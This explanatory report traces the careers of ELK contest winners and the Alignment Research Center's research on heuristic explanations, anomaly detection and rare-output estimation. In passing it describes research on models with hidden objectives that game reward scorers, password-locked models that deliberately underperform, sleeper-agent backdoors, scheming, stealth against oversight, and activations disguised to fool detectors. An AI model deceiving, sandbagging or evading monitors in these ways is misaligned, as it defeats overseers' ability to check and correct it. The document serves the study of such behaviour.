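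Marks has done the most recent work of this kind. In 2025, when he was at Anthropic, he and his colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score AI answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three discovered the objective. Those three used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model's answers reveal the objective. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals or training data.

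As with the Python vault, the designers know the right answer, so they can score an investigation against it. The model was still in use in 2026, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including Marks, tested natural language autoencoders on it.

Between those two projects Marks worked with Adam Karvonen and others on activation oracles, and these come nearest to the reporter that ARC had described. Anthropic explains an oracle as a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers any question about them in plain English. To make one, the researchers insert the activations in place of some of the words in the prompt and train on three kinds of example:

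- questions about how the target model will behave, given hidden instructions such as to act like a pirate;
- yes/no questions about a text that the target model has read, for example whether its tone is positive;
- requests to fill in the words that came before or after the point at which the researchers took the activations.

The oracle then has to handle questions it never trained on. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word but never to say it, even when asked. The researchers gave the oracle the model's activations and asked, "What is the secret word?" Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such auditing tasks, even though they had trained only on activations from the original model, before it learned its secret. On the fourth, clever prompts that got the target model to reveal its secret worked better.

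An oracle is much more capable than a probe, which makes its answers harder to trust. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several clues about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle might infer this from the clues and report it as the model's own conclusion. A linear probe is too simple to do much reasoning, so its output is more likely to reflect something that was already in the model.

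The training examples also have the weakness that ARC identified in 2021. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that supervised methods of this kind can learn only from cases where researchers already know what the activations contain, and must generalize to the rest. In the contest's terms, researchers train an oracle on easy cases, and its objective does not favor a direct translator over a human simulator. Anthropic's summary of the oracles does not mention ELK, although Marks had cited the ELK report in 2023.

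### Counting the winners

On a strict reading, five of the 32 people on ARC's list kept studying what models know but do not say: Marks, Patel, Varma, Schouten and Thomas. Each worked on detecting what a model takes to be true or when the evidence it presents is false. Counting hidden abilities as well as hidden beliefs adds Krasheninnikov. Including sparse autoencoders adds Cunningham and, for consistency, Jermyn and Schiefer, which brings the total to nine. Huebner's help with a draft isn't enough to include him.

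ARC published only names, so some identifications are less certain than others. Varma's is the most certain, because Rohin Shah advised his contest entry and co-wrote the 2023 paper. Marks and Patel thank each other in their papers, and Marks cites the ELK report. Cunningham and Krasheninnikov have unusual names and worked on closely related subjects. Nate Thomas is a more common name, but an unrelated person is unlikely to have co-written a benchmark that includes ARC's diamond. Schouten's identification is the least certain, because his paper's only link to ARC is its subject. If he is not the person ARC named, the strict count falls to four.

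Other matches are too uncertain to use. Marks and Tegmark thank a Kevin Ro Wang for finding a typo, and Anthropic's 2023 team included a B. Chen, but neither name is enough to identify the winners Kevin Wang and Bryan Chen. The true number could also be higher because of unpublished work. Of the nine, Marks has the longest public record on this question, with work in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

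## What did the other winners and the unpaid entrants do?

The winners who moved away from ELK mostly went to other parts of AI safety, and many had worked in the field before 2022. Several took up model evaluation, which means testing what an AI system can do. Entrants who won nothing are harder to trace, though a few wrote candidly about the experience. The clearest story of a changed career is one participant's account of a friend.

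### From what models know to what they can do

Beth Barnes, who shared a prize with Nate Thomas for the sequence of reporters, left OpenAI in 2022 to start an evaluations team at ARC, which had just awarded her the prize. The team became an independent nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in 2023, and Barnes runs it. The contest may not have led to her move, because she had already worked with ARC's founder, Paul Christiano. They had written together in 2020 about using debates between AI systems as a form of oversight. According to her METR staff profile, *Beth Barnes*, she had also studied ways of supervising very capable systems at OpenAI and forecast AI progress with DeepMind's chief scientist.

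METR's best-known measurement rates a model by the length of the tasks it can finish, where length means the time a skilled person needs. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which Barnes co-wrote, researchers gave models software and machine-learning tasks with known human times. They fitted each model's results with a curve,

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

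where *t* is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is one hour and β is 1, the model finishes about 73 percent of half-hour tasks and 27 percent of two-hour tasks. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

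Scoring such a coding task doesn't require a reporter, because running the code shows whether it works. The score can still understate the model's ability if the model deliberately underperforms, as did the password-locked models Krasheninnikov helped study.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Barnes worried that AI companies' internal models could become arbitrarily more capable than any model that had been properly overseen. She also argued that getting AI's benefits sooner did not justify even a 1 percent risk of an AI takeover. TIME named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI (*Beth Barnes*, 2026).

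Mary Phuong, who won a prize in the largest family, led similar work at Google DeepMind. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, tested Gemini models on five topics:

- persuasion and deception
- cybersecurity
- spreading copies of themselves
- reasoning about and modifying themselves
- biological and nuclear risk

They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs. In the July talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) presented evaluations as a way for technical researchers to help policy and governance go well.

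Phuong then worked with Victoria Krakovna, another winner, on tests for scheming, in which a model knowingly and secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, measured two abilities that a scheming model would need: stealth, the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness, the ability to reason about itself and the setting it runs in. If a model fails these tests badly enough, its developers can argue that it couldn't do serious harm by scheming even if it tried.

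That argument avoids the ELK problem, because nobody has to find out what the model believes or intends. But it works only until models pass the tests. After that, developers need other evidence that their models aren't scheming, and an honest reporter would be one source. Phuong has since moved to limiting the harm that misaligned models could do inside the company, according to MATS's *Mary Phuong*.

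This group was already in the field before the contest. Krakovna had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for years, and in 2018 she published a well-known list of AI systems that had exploited loopholes in their objectives. In October 2022, she, Phuong, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar published a paper with three others on goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though all the feedback it received was correct. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and lost points.

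"Follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" fit the training data equally well, just as the human simulator and the direct translator do in the SmartVault problem. But the paper is about a system's goals, and it doesn't propose a way to elicit the system's knowledge.

### Anthropic, agents, governance and digital minds

Among the winners whose earlier careers are well known, the timing best fits a change of direction for Adam Jermyn, who was an astrophysicist at the Flatiron Institute in New York. In November 2022, he, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger published a study of how to train small networks so that each neuron responds to only one thing. Schiefer was already publishing with Anthropic by the middle of that year, and Jermyn joined the company later. The dates suggest that the contest led to Jermyn's move, but they don't establish it.

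Both men also contributed to Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. The researchers trained such models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behavior. Christiano and Holden Karnofsky were among the other authors.

Abram Demski was already a specialist in the theory of agents. In 2018, he and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had described the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. James Payor, another winner, worked on a neighboring subject. Andrew Critch wrote in 2023 about a lemma that Payor had found in provability logic, where □*x* means "*x* is provable":

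If □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* is provable, then *x* is provable.

Suppose each agent in a group cooperates once it can prove that if the group's cooperation is provable, then everyone in the group will cooperate. By Payor's lemma, they all cooperate. Critch valued the lemma because its proof is much shorter than the usual route through Löb's theorem, an older result about provability.

David Dalrymple and Yonadav Shavit turned to governance and to running research programs. Both had received retroactive prizes for ideas they proposed before the contest opened. In 2023, Shavit published a plan for checking whether AI developers obey rules on large training runs. Under this plan, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the network they were training, and inspectors would use the snapshots to check the developer's account of the run. Later that year, at OpenAI, he led a paper on practices for governing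 AI agents.

Dalrymple became a program director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, in 2023. The next year he was the lead author of a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. It calls for a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves an AI system meets the specification in that model. This approach avoids ELK if people can inspect the separate model of the world, because they then don't have to extract one from the AI. They still have to build a model accurate enough for the proof to apply to the real world, and ARC had worried that people might not understand the best available model.

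Carl Shulman had written about the risks of advanced AI for more than a decade before winning a prize. In 2021, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an essay on what people might owe digital minds. Derek Shiller is very probably the philosopher of that name at Rethink Priorities, a research organization. He argued in 2017 that humanity might have moral reasons to let artificial beings replace it, and in 2024 he published on whether digital systems could be conscious.

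Some winners, including "P", Bryan Chen and Kevin Wang, cannot be traced. The people described above sign papers or hold public posts, so they are an unrepresentative sample, and the remaining winners did not necessarily give up AI safety.

### Twenty to thirty hours

Karnofsky collected no prize, but he gave the fullest account of how much time an entry took. In comments under *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, he first reported spending 10 to 15 hours reading the report, thinking about counterexamples on walks, and sending the Alignment Research Center (ARC) a batch of rough ideas. At that point he didn't think he was clearly on track for a prize. He later estimated that his proposals had taken another 10 to 15 hours, for a total of 20 to 30. ARC would have paid him $15,000, or $500 to $750 an hour.

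Karnofsky wrote that much of the time had felt like leisure. He had not found a solution that excited him as progress on alignment, but he now understood the report well enough to nitpick it, which had been his goal. He had almost no formal technical education and had never written his own machine-learning code. But he had discussed AI at length with Christiano, so his hours are a poor guide to how long someone without those discussions would have needed.

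Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report but didn't work at ARC, made a similar estimate for herself. She estimated that she would have needed about 10 hours to read the finished report and come up with an initial idea, then another 10 to turn it into an algorithm with a counterexample. She gave herself a 50 percent chance of winning the $5,000 prize. At those odds, she would work an average of 40 hours per prize and earn $125 an hour, not counting the chance of a larger award.

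An ARC employee said that someone with a technical degree who was new to alignment might be a good fit for the field if they produced a decent proposal in about 30 hours, or in 2 to 8 hours if they had already thought about alignment a lot. The employee added that taking longer was not evidence of a poor fit. The invitation still intimidated some people. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience came up with two strategies after two hours of reading, assumed that anything so easy must be wrong, and didn't want to waste ARC's time by submitting them. ARC's staff asked to see them anyway.

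### Proposals that won little or nothing

The Alignment Research Center paid nothing for 141 of the 197 proposals. One entrant who received an honorable mention published a full text under the heading of "mind-blindness". It tries to stop a reporter from containing a model of what people believe, using two extra networks. The first is a deliberate human simulator, trained to predict people's answers. The second is a detector, which looks at the reporter's activations and tries to predict the simulator's. The reporter then trains against the detector, with an objective of roughly this form:

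L = L(answers) − λ L(detector).

The reporter scores better when its own errors are small and the detector's are large, and λ sets how much weight the detector's errors get. The entrant reasoned that a dishonest reporter could easily disguise its answers, but that hiding every trace of simulating a person would be much harder.

The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter could scramble its computation. Cryptographers think it plausible that one can rewrite a program so that it still works but reveals almost nothing about how. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating honestly, even a scrambled simulator may take less, and the detector won't flag it.

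A commenter thought scrambling would take an absurd amount of computation and pointed to a published method that would need about 10²⁷ years to scramble a circuit for multiplying two-bit numbers. ARC's side answered that scrambling increases the computation only by a constant factor, whereas the gap between simulation and translation could be arbitrarily large, and that much weaker scrambling would probably be enough. The commenter also argued that the rest of a network has to be able to read its activations, so another network should be able to learn to read them.

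Later experiments gave ARC's side some support. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers using methods simpler than cryptography could often make a language model misbehave while its activations looked harmless to detectors. But those detectors were trained to detect harmful behavior, not a simulated person.

Another entrant, whose name was not on the list, had tried to pick out honest reporters after training by running many trained reporters on random inputs far from the training data. The entrant expected human simulators to be more common than direct translators, so unusual reporters would be more likely to be honest. In the discussion that followed, someone pointed out that simulators can be unusual too. If a simulator can have any combination of 20 harmless quirks on strange inputs, there are about a million kinds of simulator, and the honest reporter is only one of many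 unusual reporters. The entrant then called the approach an interesting dead end and concluded that a solution would have to build in some prior preference for honest reporters, much as ARC had said when it asked for a regularizer.

### "Not even wrong"

*Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?* is by a pseudonymous entrant who wanted to find out whether to move into the field. ARC answered their submission with short comments on how they had found the problem, but none on their analysis, and didn't reply to a follow-up. The entrant suspected that their work was too confused even to refute, and asked how an outsider could find out why.

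Their submission had reduced the SmartVault to three true-or-false values. The Observable, O, is true if a diamond is visible, whether real or fake. The Secret, S, is true if the diamond is fake. The Answer should be "O and not S". People can see only O, so their labels can't distinguish an agent that answers "O and not S" from one that answers "O". The entrant concluded that nobody could solve the problem without relaxing one of its assumptions.

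One reader replied that three values remove the easy cases a method might extrapolate from, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Another had taken for granted that some assumption had to be relaxed and thought the contest was about finding the best one, and the two had agreed from the start without noticing.

throwaway8238, as the entrant signed their replies, kept to the conclusion but narrowed it. They thought it impossible to elicit latent knowledge from an arbitrary AI system, but perhaps possible for one built with a known technique on known hardware. This is closer to ARC's position than it sounds, since ARC also expected a solution to depend on the network's internal structure.

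By then throwaway8238 was less discouraged. They wrote that ARC had handled hundreds of submissions, so its silence was "a weak signal, if a signal at all". They thought they should have stated their assumptions at the start. Their interest had mostly shifted to how the field could work with people who share its goals but not its background. Because they used a pseudonym, we can't tell whether they ever changed careers.

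They had also complained that after enough examples it was hard to tell which assumptions the contest allowed. A participant who had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety wrote in a later review of the ELK report that people around them kept asking whether ELK was the whole of alignment, and where a superhuman predictor that hadn't already taken over was supposed to come from. The participant also wasn't convinced by ARC's reasons for rejecting a proposal over one conceivable failure, and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduced the risk.

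This participant still valued the contest highly, and benefited most from watching ARC propose strategies and break them. They remembered people trading ideas over lunch and dinner in January and February 2022 and going on weekend retreats about ELK. They guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500.

The participant had also invited a friend from the University of Pennsylvania to Berkeley to work on ELK together. The friend came, met people in the field, moved there to train in technical AI safety, and by the time of the review was a research resident at Anthropic, studying how to oversee models through the reasoning they write out. The participant's best guess was that the invitation had sped up the friend's career considerably, but they weren't sure whether or when the friend would otherwise have had the chance to come.

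## How did the Alignment Research Center get from the contest problem to heuristic explanations?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) came to heuristic explanations by returning to an idea in its 2021 report. Nothing in its accounts suggests that a contest entry prompted the change. By the end of 2022, ARC had stopped looking for a training objective that favors an honest reporter and was trying to work out why a predictor makes the forecasts it does. To do that, it first had to decide what counts as an explanation of a neural network, and it was still working on this in 2026.

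A reader commenting on the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s announcement of the contest results asked how hopeful ARC now was about ELK. Mark Xu answered that after about nine months of work, ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not hit a fundamental obstacle. He put the chance of solving the entire problem in the worst case at maybe one in three. He said ARC was unlikely to settle for an easier version unless it found a counterexample showing why no full solution could exist.

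Another reader thought this policy ruled out the most promising approaches. Many models can fit the same data, so a solution has to rely on something about a model's structure, and it can't do that if it must work for every possible model. ARC kept the policy anyway. Its new approach relies on structure, but an algorithm would have to find that structure in each model.

### Estimates that new arguments can change

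*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) posed an open problem about a kind of reasoning weaker than proof. On its website, the Alignment Research Center called the problem "currently central" to its approach to ELK.

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe things they haven't proved. The paper's main example is the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If *x* being prime is independent of *x* + 2 being prime, the probability that both are prime is about 1/(ln N)². This estimate gives about 5,200 pairs up to a million, and the number keeps growing with N.

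The step from one prime to two uses the presumption of independence. Someone who has estimates for P(A) and P(B), and knows of no link between A and B, guesses that

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

This estimate can be revised. If *x* is an odd prime, then *x* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent. A correction can also overturn an estimate. The same reasoning initially predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one number in every such pair is even, and 2 is the only even prime.

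Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that could reason like this about any mathematical quantity, and called it a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess,

Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ).

A heuristic estimator always gives a number, even with no arguments, and each new argument can change that number, whereas a program that checks proofs establishes nothing about a statement until it receives a valid proof.

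Suppose that *a* and *b* are fair random bits, and X is the probability that three statements are all true: *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *a* = *b*. Each statement has a probability of 1/2. An estimator with no arguments presumes that they are independent and returns

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

Now someone supplies an argument π, which points out that if *a* and *b* are both 1, they must be equal. The third statement therefore adds no further condition, and the estimator returns

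1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4,

which is correct. Comparing the statements two at a time would not have revealed the mistake, because any two of them really are independent. A neural network's output can depend on thousands of activations with links like this among them, and an explanation of the network would have to include the links that matter.

The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, repeating or reordering the arguments shouldn't change the estimate, and a proof should count as an argument. The authors knew of no estimator with all six. The list doesn't require each valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, though that might seem like an obvious property to include. If an estimate is nearly right because two oversights cancel out, correcting only one makes it worse. Someone who chose which arguments to supply could therefore skew the estimate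 without saying anything false.

The authors sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory to see how widely this reasoning applies. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures, but warned against taking the figure too seriously.

### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this idea to the SmartVault. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an input when the model's output arises for a different internal reason than it did on trusted data. For the vault, it would work like this:

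1. The designers collect cases in which the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera and nobody has tampered with the sensors.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation, π, of how the predictor's weights produce this forecast so often. It might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.
3. The predictor forecasts a diamond on camera for a new plan, and the algorithm checks whether π accounts for that forecast too.
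4. If it doesn't, the system treats the plan as possible tampering.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The atoms in front of the camera have changed, so π no longer explains the picture. ARC argued that even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the test. Normally the diamond stays the same because small disturbances don't move its atoms, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to put identical atoms in their place.

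In practice, an explanation would contain many mechanisms, and tampering might be one of them, because the predictor may give it a small probability even in clean cases. To illustrate ARC's proposal for handling this with invented numbers, suppose 95 percent of the forecasts about the diamond arise because nobody tries to steal it, 4.99 percent because a guard stops the thief, and 0.01 percent because of tampering. The designers don't know which mechanisms are bad, but they are confident that the bad ones account for less than 0.1 percent. They therefore accept any set of mechanisms that explains at least 99.9 percent of the forecasts as possibly the complete set of good ones.

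For each new case, the algorithm looks for the acceptable selection that explains the forecast least well. If the forecast arises from tampering, the algorithm can leave tampering out and still have an acceptable selection. That selection doesn't explain the forecast, so the algorithm flags the case. If a guard stops the thief, leaving the guard out would drop the selection to about 95 percent, so every acceptable selection includes the guard and explains the forecast, and the case passes.

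This replaces the search for a direct translator because nobody has to translate the predictor's state into human terms. The detector only has to check whether the same mechanism is at work, and that mechanism can involve concepts that no person has. The designers also don't train a reporter, so training can't favor a human simulator. But they do need an explanation of the predictor, and they learn only whether the diamond is on camera for the usual reason.

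If nobody attempted a robbery in the training cases and the AI system later stops a robber with a new defense, the detector may flag this as it would tampering, even though the diamond is safe. To distinguish the two, ARC suggested adding a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defense, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is safe, as on an ordinary day, whereas after tampering they agree because the robber altered both. The algorithm would therefore look for an explanation of the sensors' agreement as well as of each reading. ARC set the details aside until it had a better idea of what explanations would look like.

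Existing models don't pose hard cases of ELK, so the Alignment Research Center also wanted a problem that researchers could study in those models. It suggested backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a model shows only when its input contains a secret trigger. A researcher can build a backdoor into a very small model and then test whether a detector flags the behavior when it is triggered. ARC hoped that such a detector might also catch a model that had behaved well in training only to avoid correction.

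At that point, ARC was spending about a third of its research on defining explanations and another third on using them to detect anomalies. It also had to find explanations for real networks, and thought there was a good chance this would be impossible. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC's follow-up, examined another possible obstacle, which was that telling apart two mechanisms that lead to the same forecast might take too much computation even with a good explanation.

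### No credit to the contest

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2021 report suggested examining why a predictor's forecasts are consistent with each other. In the anomaly-detection post, ARC wrote that this approach had been its top candidate for a solution and that it had come to focus almost entirely on it over the previous year. The post credits Redwood Research with another possible definition of an explanation and other researchers with earlier work on backdoors, but it doesn't mention the contest.

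The entries may still have influenced ARC indirectly. ARC had just read 197 proposals, most of them from a few families it could already defeat, and this may have made its remaining idea look better, though ARC never wrote that it did.

In 2023, a LessWrong curator recommending the post said they weren't aware of any submitted solution that had been judged "incredibly promising", or at least not a new one. This was an outsider's impression, but it agrees with ARC's statement that it had a counterexample for every family of strategies.

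### Scoring an explanation

ARC spent much of the next two years on what makes an estimate or an explanation good. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it returns 1/8 but can already predict that this is too low, it should have returned a higher number. The paper also states the no-coincidence principle, which is that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. Mathematicians use this principle informally when they expect a striking pattern to have a reason, and ARC's later plans depend on it.

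In 2024, ARC also proposed surprise accounting as a way to score explanations. It adds the surprise in the explanation to the surprise that remains after accepting it, and a lower total is better. Suppose a model gives safe answers to all of 1,000 questions. If each answer seemed as uncertain as a coin flip, the result would contain 1,000 bits of surprise. An explanation that takes 40 bits and makes each safe answer 99 percent likely leaves about 15 bits, for a total of about 55. Listing the 1,000 answers leaves no surprise but takes 1,000 bits, which is no better than having no explanation.

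### Outputs too rare to sample

An AI system might behave well in every test and still do something terrible on one input in a billion. If researchers could estimate the probability of such a failure from the system's internals, they could train the system to lower it without finding the input. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried a simple version of this in ARC's first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

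They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token next. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random texts of each kind. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would miss a one-in-a-million token about 94 percent of the time.

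One of the methods used the presumption of independence. It split each of the model's final activation vectors into two uncorrelated parts and treated the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turned 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would produce the token. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the model's scores. The other two used importance sampling. They searched for texts that make the token more likely, sampled those texts more often, and then corrected for the oversampling.

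Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero when the estimate is right. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. All the methods beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling tended to do better than ARC's approach.

ARC had a reason to continue anyway. Importance sampling has to find texts that produce the output, so it will probably fail if those texts are very hard to find, for example because a model produces the output only when given a password that nobody can guess. A method that works from the activations might still give a useful estimate.

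In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found faults in both the method and the test. Uncorrelated parts need not be independent, and language models' activations contain extreme values that make the difference matter. As a result, they found, ARC's method tended to overestimate the probability of rare events. The scoring formula also breaks down when an estimate is zero, which was common. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use.

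Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that approaches the rare event in stages, at each stage keeping only the activations closest to producing the token. Their method was more accurate than ARC's on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, and the two methods were nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit, ARC's method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

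In late 2024, the Alignment Research Center published an overview by Jacob Hilton that presented these projects as parts of a single plan. ARC would use heuristic explanations to detect anomalies and estimate how likely rare outputs are, then use those abilities to solve ELK and to catch models that only pretend to be aligned. ARC still aimed to solve ELK, but now expected to need several other results first.

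### Doing better than random sampling

ARC chose a more specific target in 2025. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, suggests one reason it needed to. The visitor thought ELK made sense philosophically but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

The new target was to outperform random sampling at estimating what a network will do. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes this target as more concrete and more directly useful than earlier goals. The post introduces the matching sampling principle, which is roughly that whatever people can estimate by running a network on random inputs, they can estimate at least as well, with the same amount of computation, by analyzing how the network works.

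This could matter for estimating the risk of rare disasters. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take about 10¹⁸ random trials to see one disaster. Someone who understood the system well enough to know the conditions could estimate each probability from a few million trials and multiply the three.

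The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behavior resembles the behavior already seen. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Michael Winer, illustrates this with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, they can divide the difference by 1,000 to get an estimate of 0.04. This estimate isn't mechanistic, because it assumes that the unchecked numbers lean the same way.

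A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the scores are balanced and unrelated. The 1,000 checked numbers then give no information about the others, so its estimate is the difference of 40 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the scores behave like coin flips, the true average will typically be about 0.00003 from zero, so the second estimate is much closer. If they don't, somebody should be able to point out why, and the estimator can take that into account.

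The same caution matters for a deceptive model. If a model behaves well in every test because it recognizes tests, researchers who rely on sampling will conclude that it is safe. Mechanistic estimation does not involve inferring safety from good behavior.

### Networks with random weights

In May 2026, ARC showed that it could beat sampling for one class of networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a simple function to every result. The researchers set the weights at random and estimated a network's average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it.

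A one-neuron example shows how this is possible. Suppose that the neuron's input follows a standard bell curve and that the neuron replaces negative numbers with zero. Calculus gives its average output exactly:

1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Someone who ran the neuron on 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

For a whole network, the algorithm describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants, which are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, and the second measure how much the activations vary, separately and together. Higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's until it reaches the output. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate for wide networks but takes more computation.

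Wu and colleagues proved that for high accuracy and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes longer than their best algorithm by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, though they also tested others. With 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the researchers' unoptimized code spends most of its running time on other steps.

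The algorithm did especially well on rare events. With only enough compute to draw about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error of less than 30 percent. It beat every other method the researchers tried until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times lower than sampling could estimate. This was a clear advance on the 2024 results, in which ARC's approach had lost to a search for bad inputs.

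But a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it contains no goals or deception to explain. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to copy another one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees hold only for random weights. For trained networks, they expect to need information about how training shaped the weights.

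Winer's reason for recording that information during training, instead of looking for it afterward, was that scrambled computation could defeat ARC's plan. ARC had raised the same objection in 2022 to detecting a human simulator from its activations. ARC's answer was to watch each structure appear as training creates it. This resembles the contest strategy of growing a reporter along with the predictor, but Winer doesn't connect the two.

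In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched another contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. The organizers can compare each estimate with the true average, whereas in 2022 ARC had to judge each entry by trying to imagine how it would fail.

### A former researcher's objections

The most detailed criticism comes from Dávid Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Matolcsi (2025) wrote in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, that he had become very skeptical of ARC's larger plan, though he expected the work to produce useful techniques. ARC supported him in writing the posts and pointed its readers to them.

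His main worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, which its weights don't contain, so an explanation of the model has to include this pairing as a brute fact. But an explanation could then also include "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" as a brute fact, and would fail to identify a model that behaves well only until it can get away with something else.

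An algorithm that tries to explain too much would also fail. Matolcsi imagined a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the same force causes both. A search for the best explanation might use up its computation rediscovering gravity before it reached anything about deception. ARC would need a way to direct the search toward what matters, and Matolcsi saw no good plan for doing this.

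Explanations that refer to goals posed another problem. People explain why there is food on supermarket shelves by saying that the staff are competent and want to stock them. Similarly, one could say the diamond appears on camera because a competent AI system wants it to, but that explanation holds whether the system guards the diamond or fakes the video.

Matolcsi also doubted that anomaly detection could distinguish new defenses from new deceptions. If a thief used microscopic robots and the AI system defended the diamond with its own, the detector might flag the defense because it was new. The detector might also miss a scheming model turning on people, because the model could be acting for the same reason it always had, to gain power.

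Estimates of rare outputs could fail for a different reason. Christiano had described a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of a particular number too large for anyone to factor yet. A random input would almost certainly not contain those factors, so even a perfect estimate of the danger would be too close to zero to affect training.

An ARC researcher replied in 2025 that false alarms, tiny probabilities and brute facts were the objections that worried them most. They had hoped to leave brute facts until later. After more discussion, they agreed with Matolcsi that ARC couldn't avoid the issue in any realistic model, because such models learn from real data. They still thought it would be easier to work out what an explanation is first.

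A longer reply came in 2026, probably from Christiano, since its writer mentioned being back at ARC. By then, ARC had decided that it should explain everything inside a purely computational system, and that only facts about the outside world could count as brute facts. For example, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing the games.

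According to the reply, "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of a model, but "the model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts wouldn't accept it. The writer also dropped the idea of choosing which behaviors to explain. ARC would instead build one explanation during training, about as large as the model, and use it to answer many questions. The writer agreed with Matolcsi that if an AI system builds another one, ARC's methods can't guarantee that the new system will be safe.

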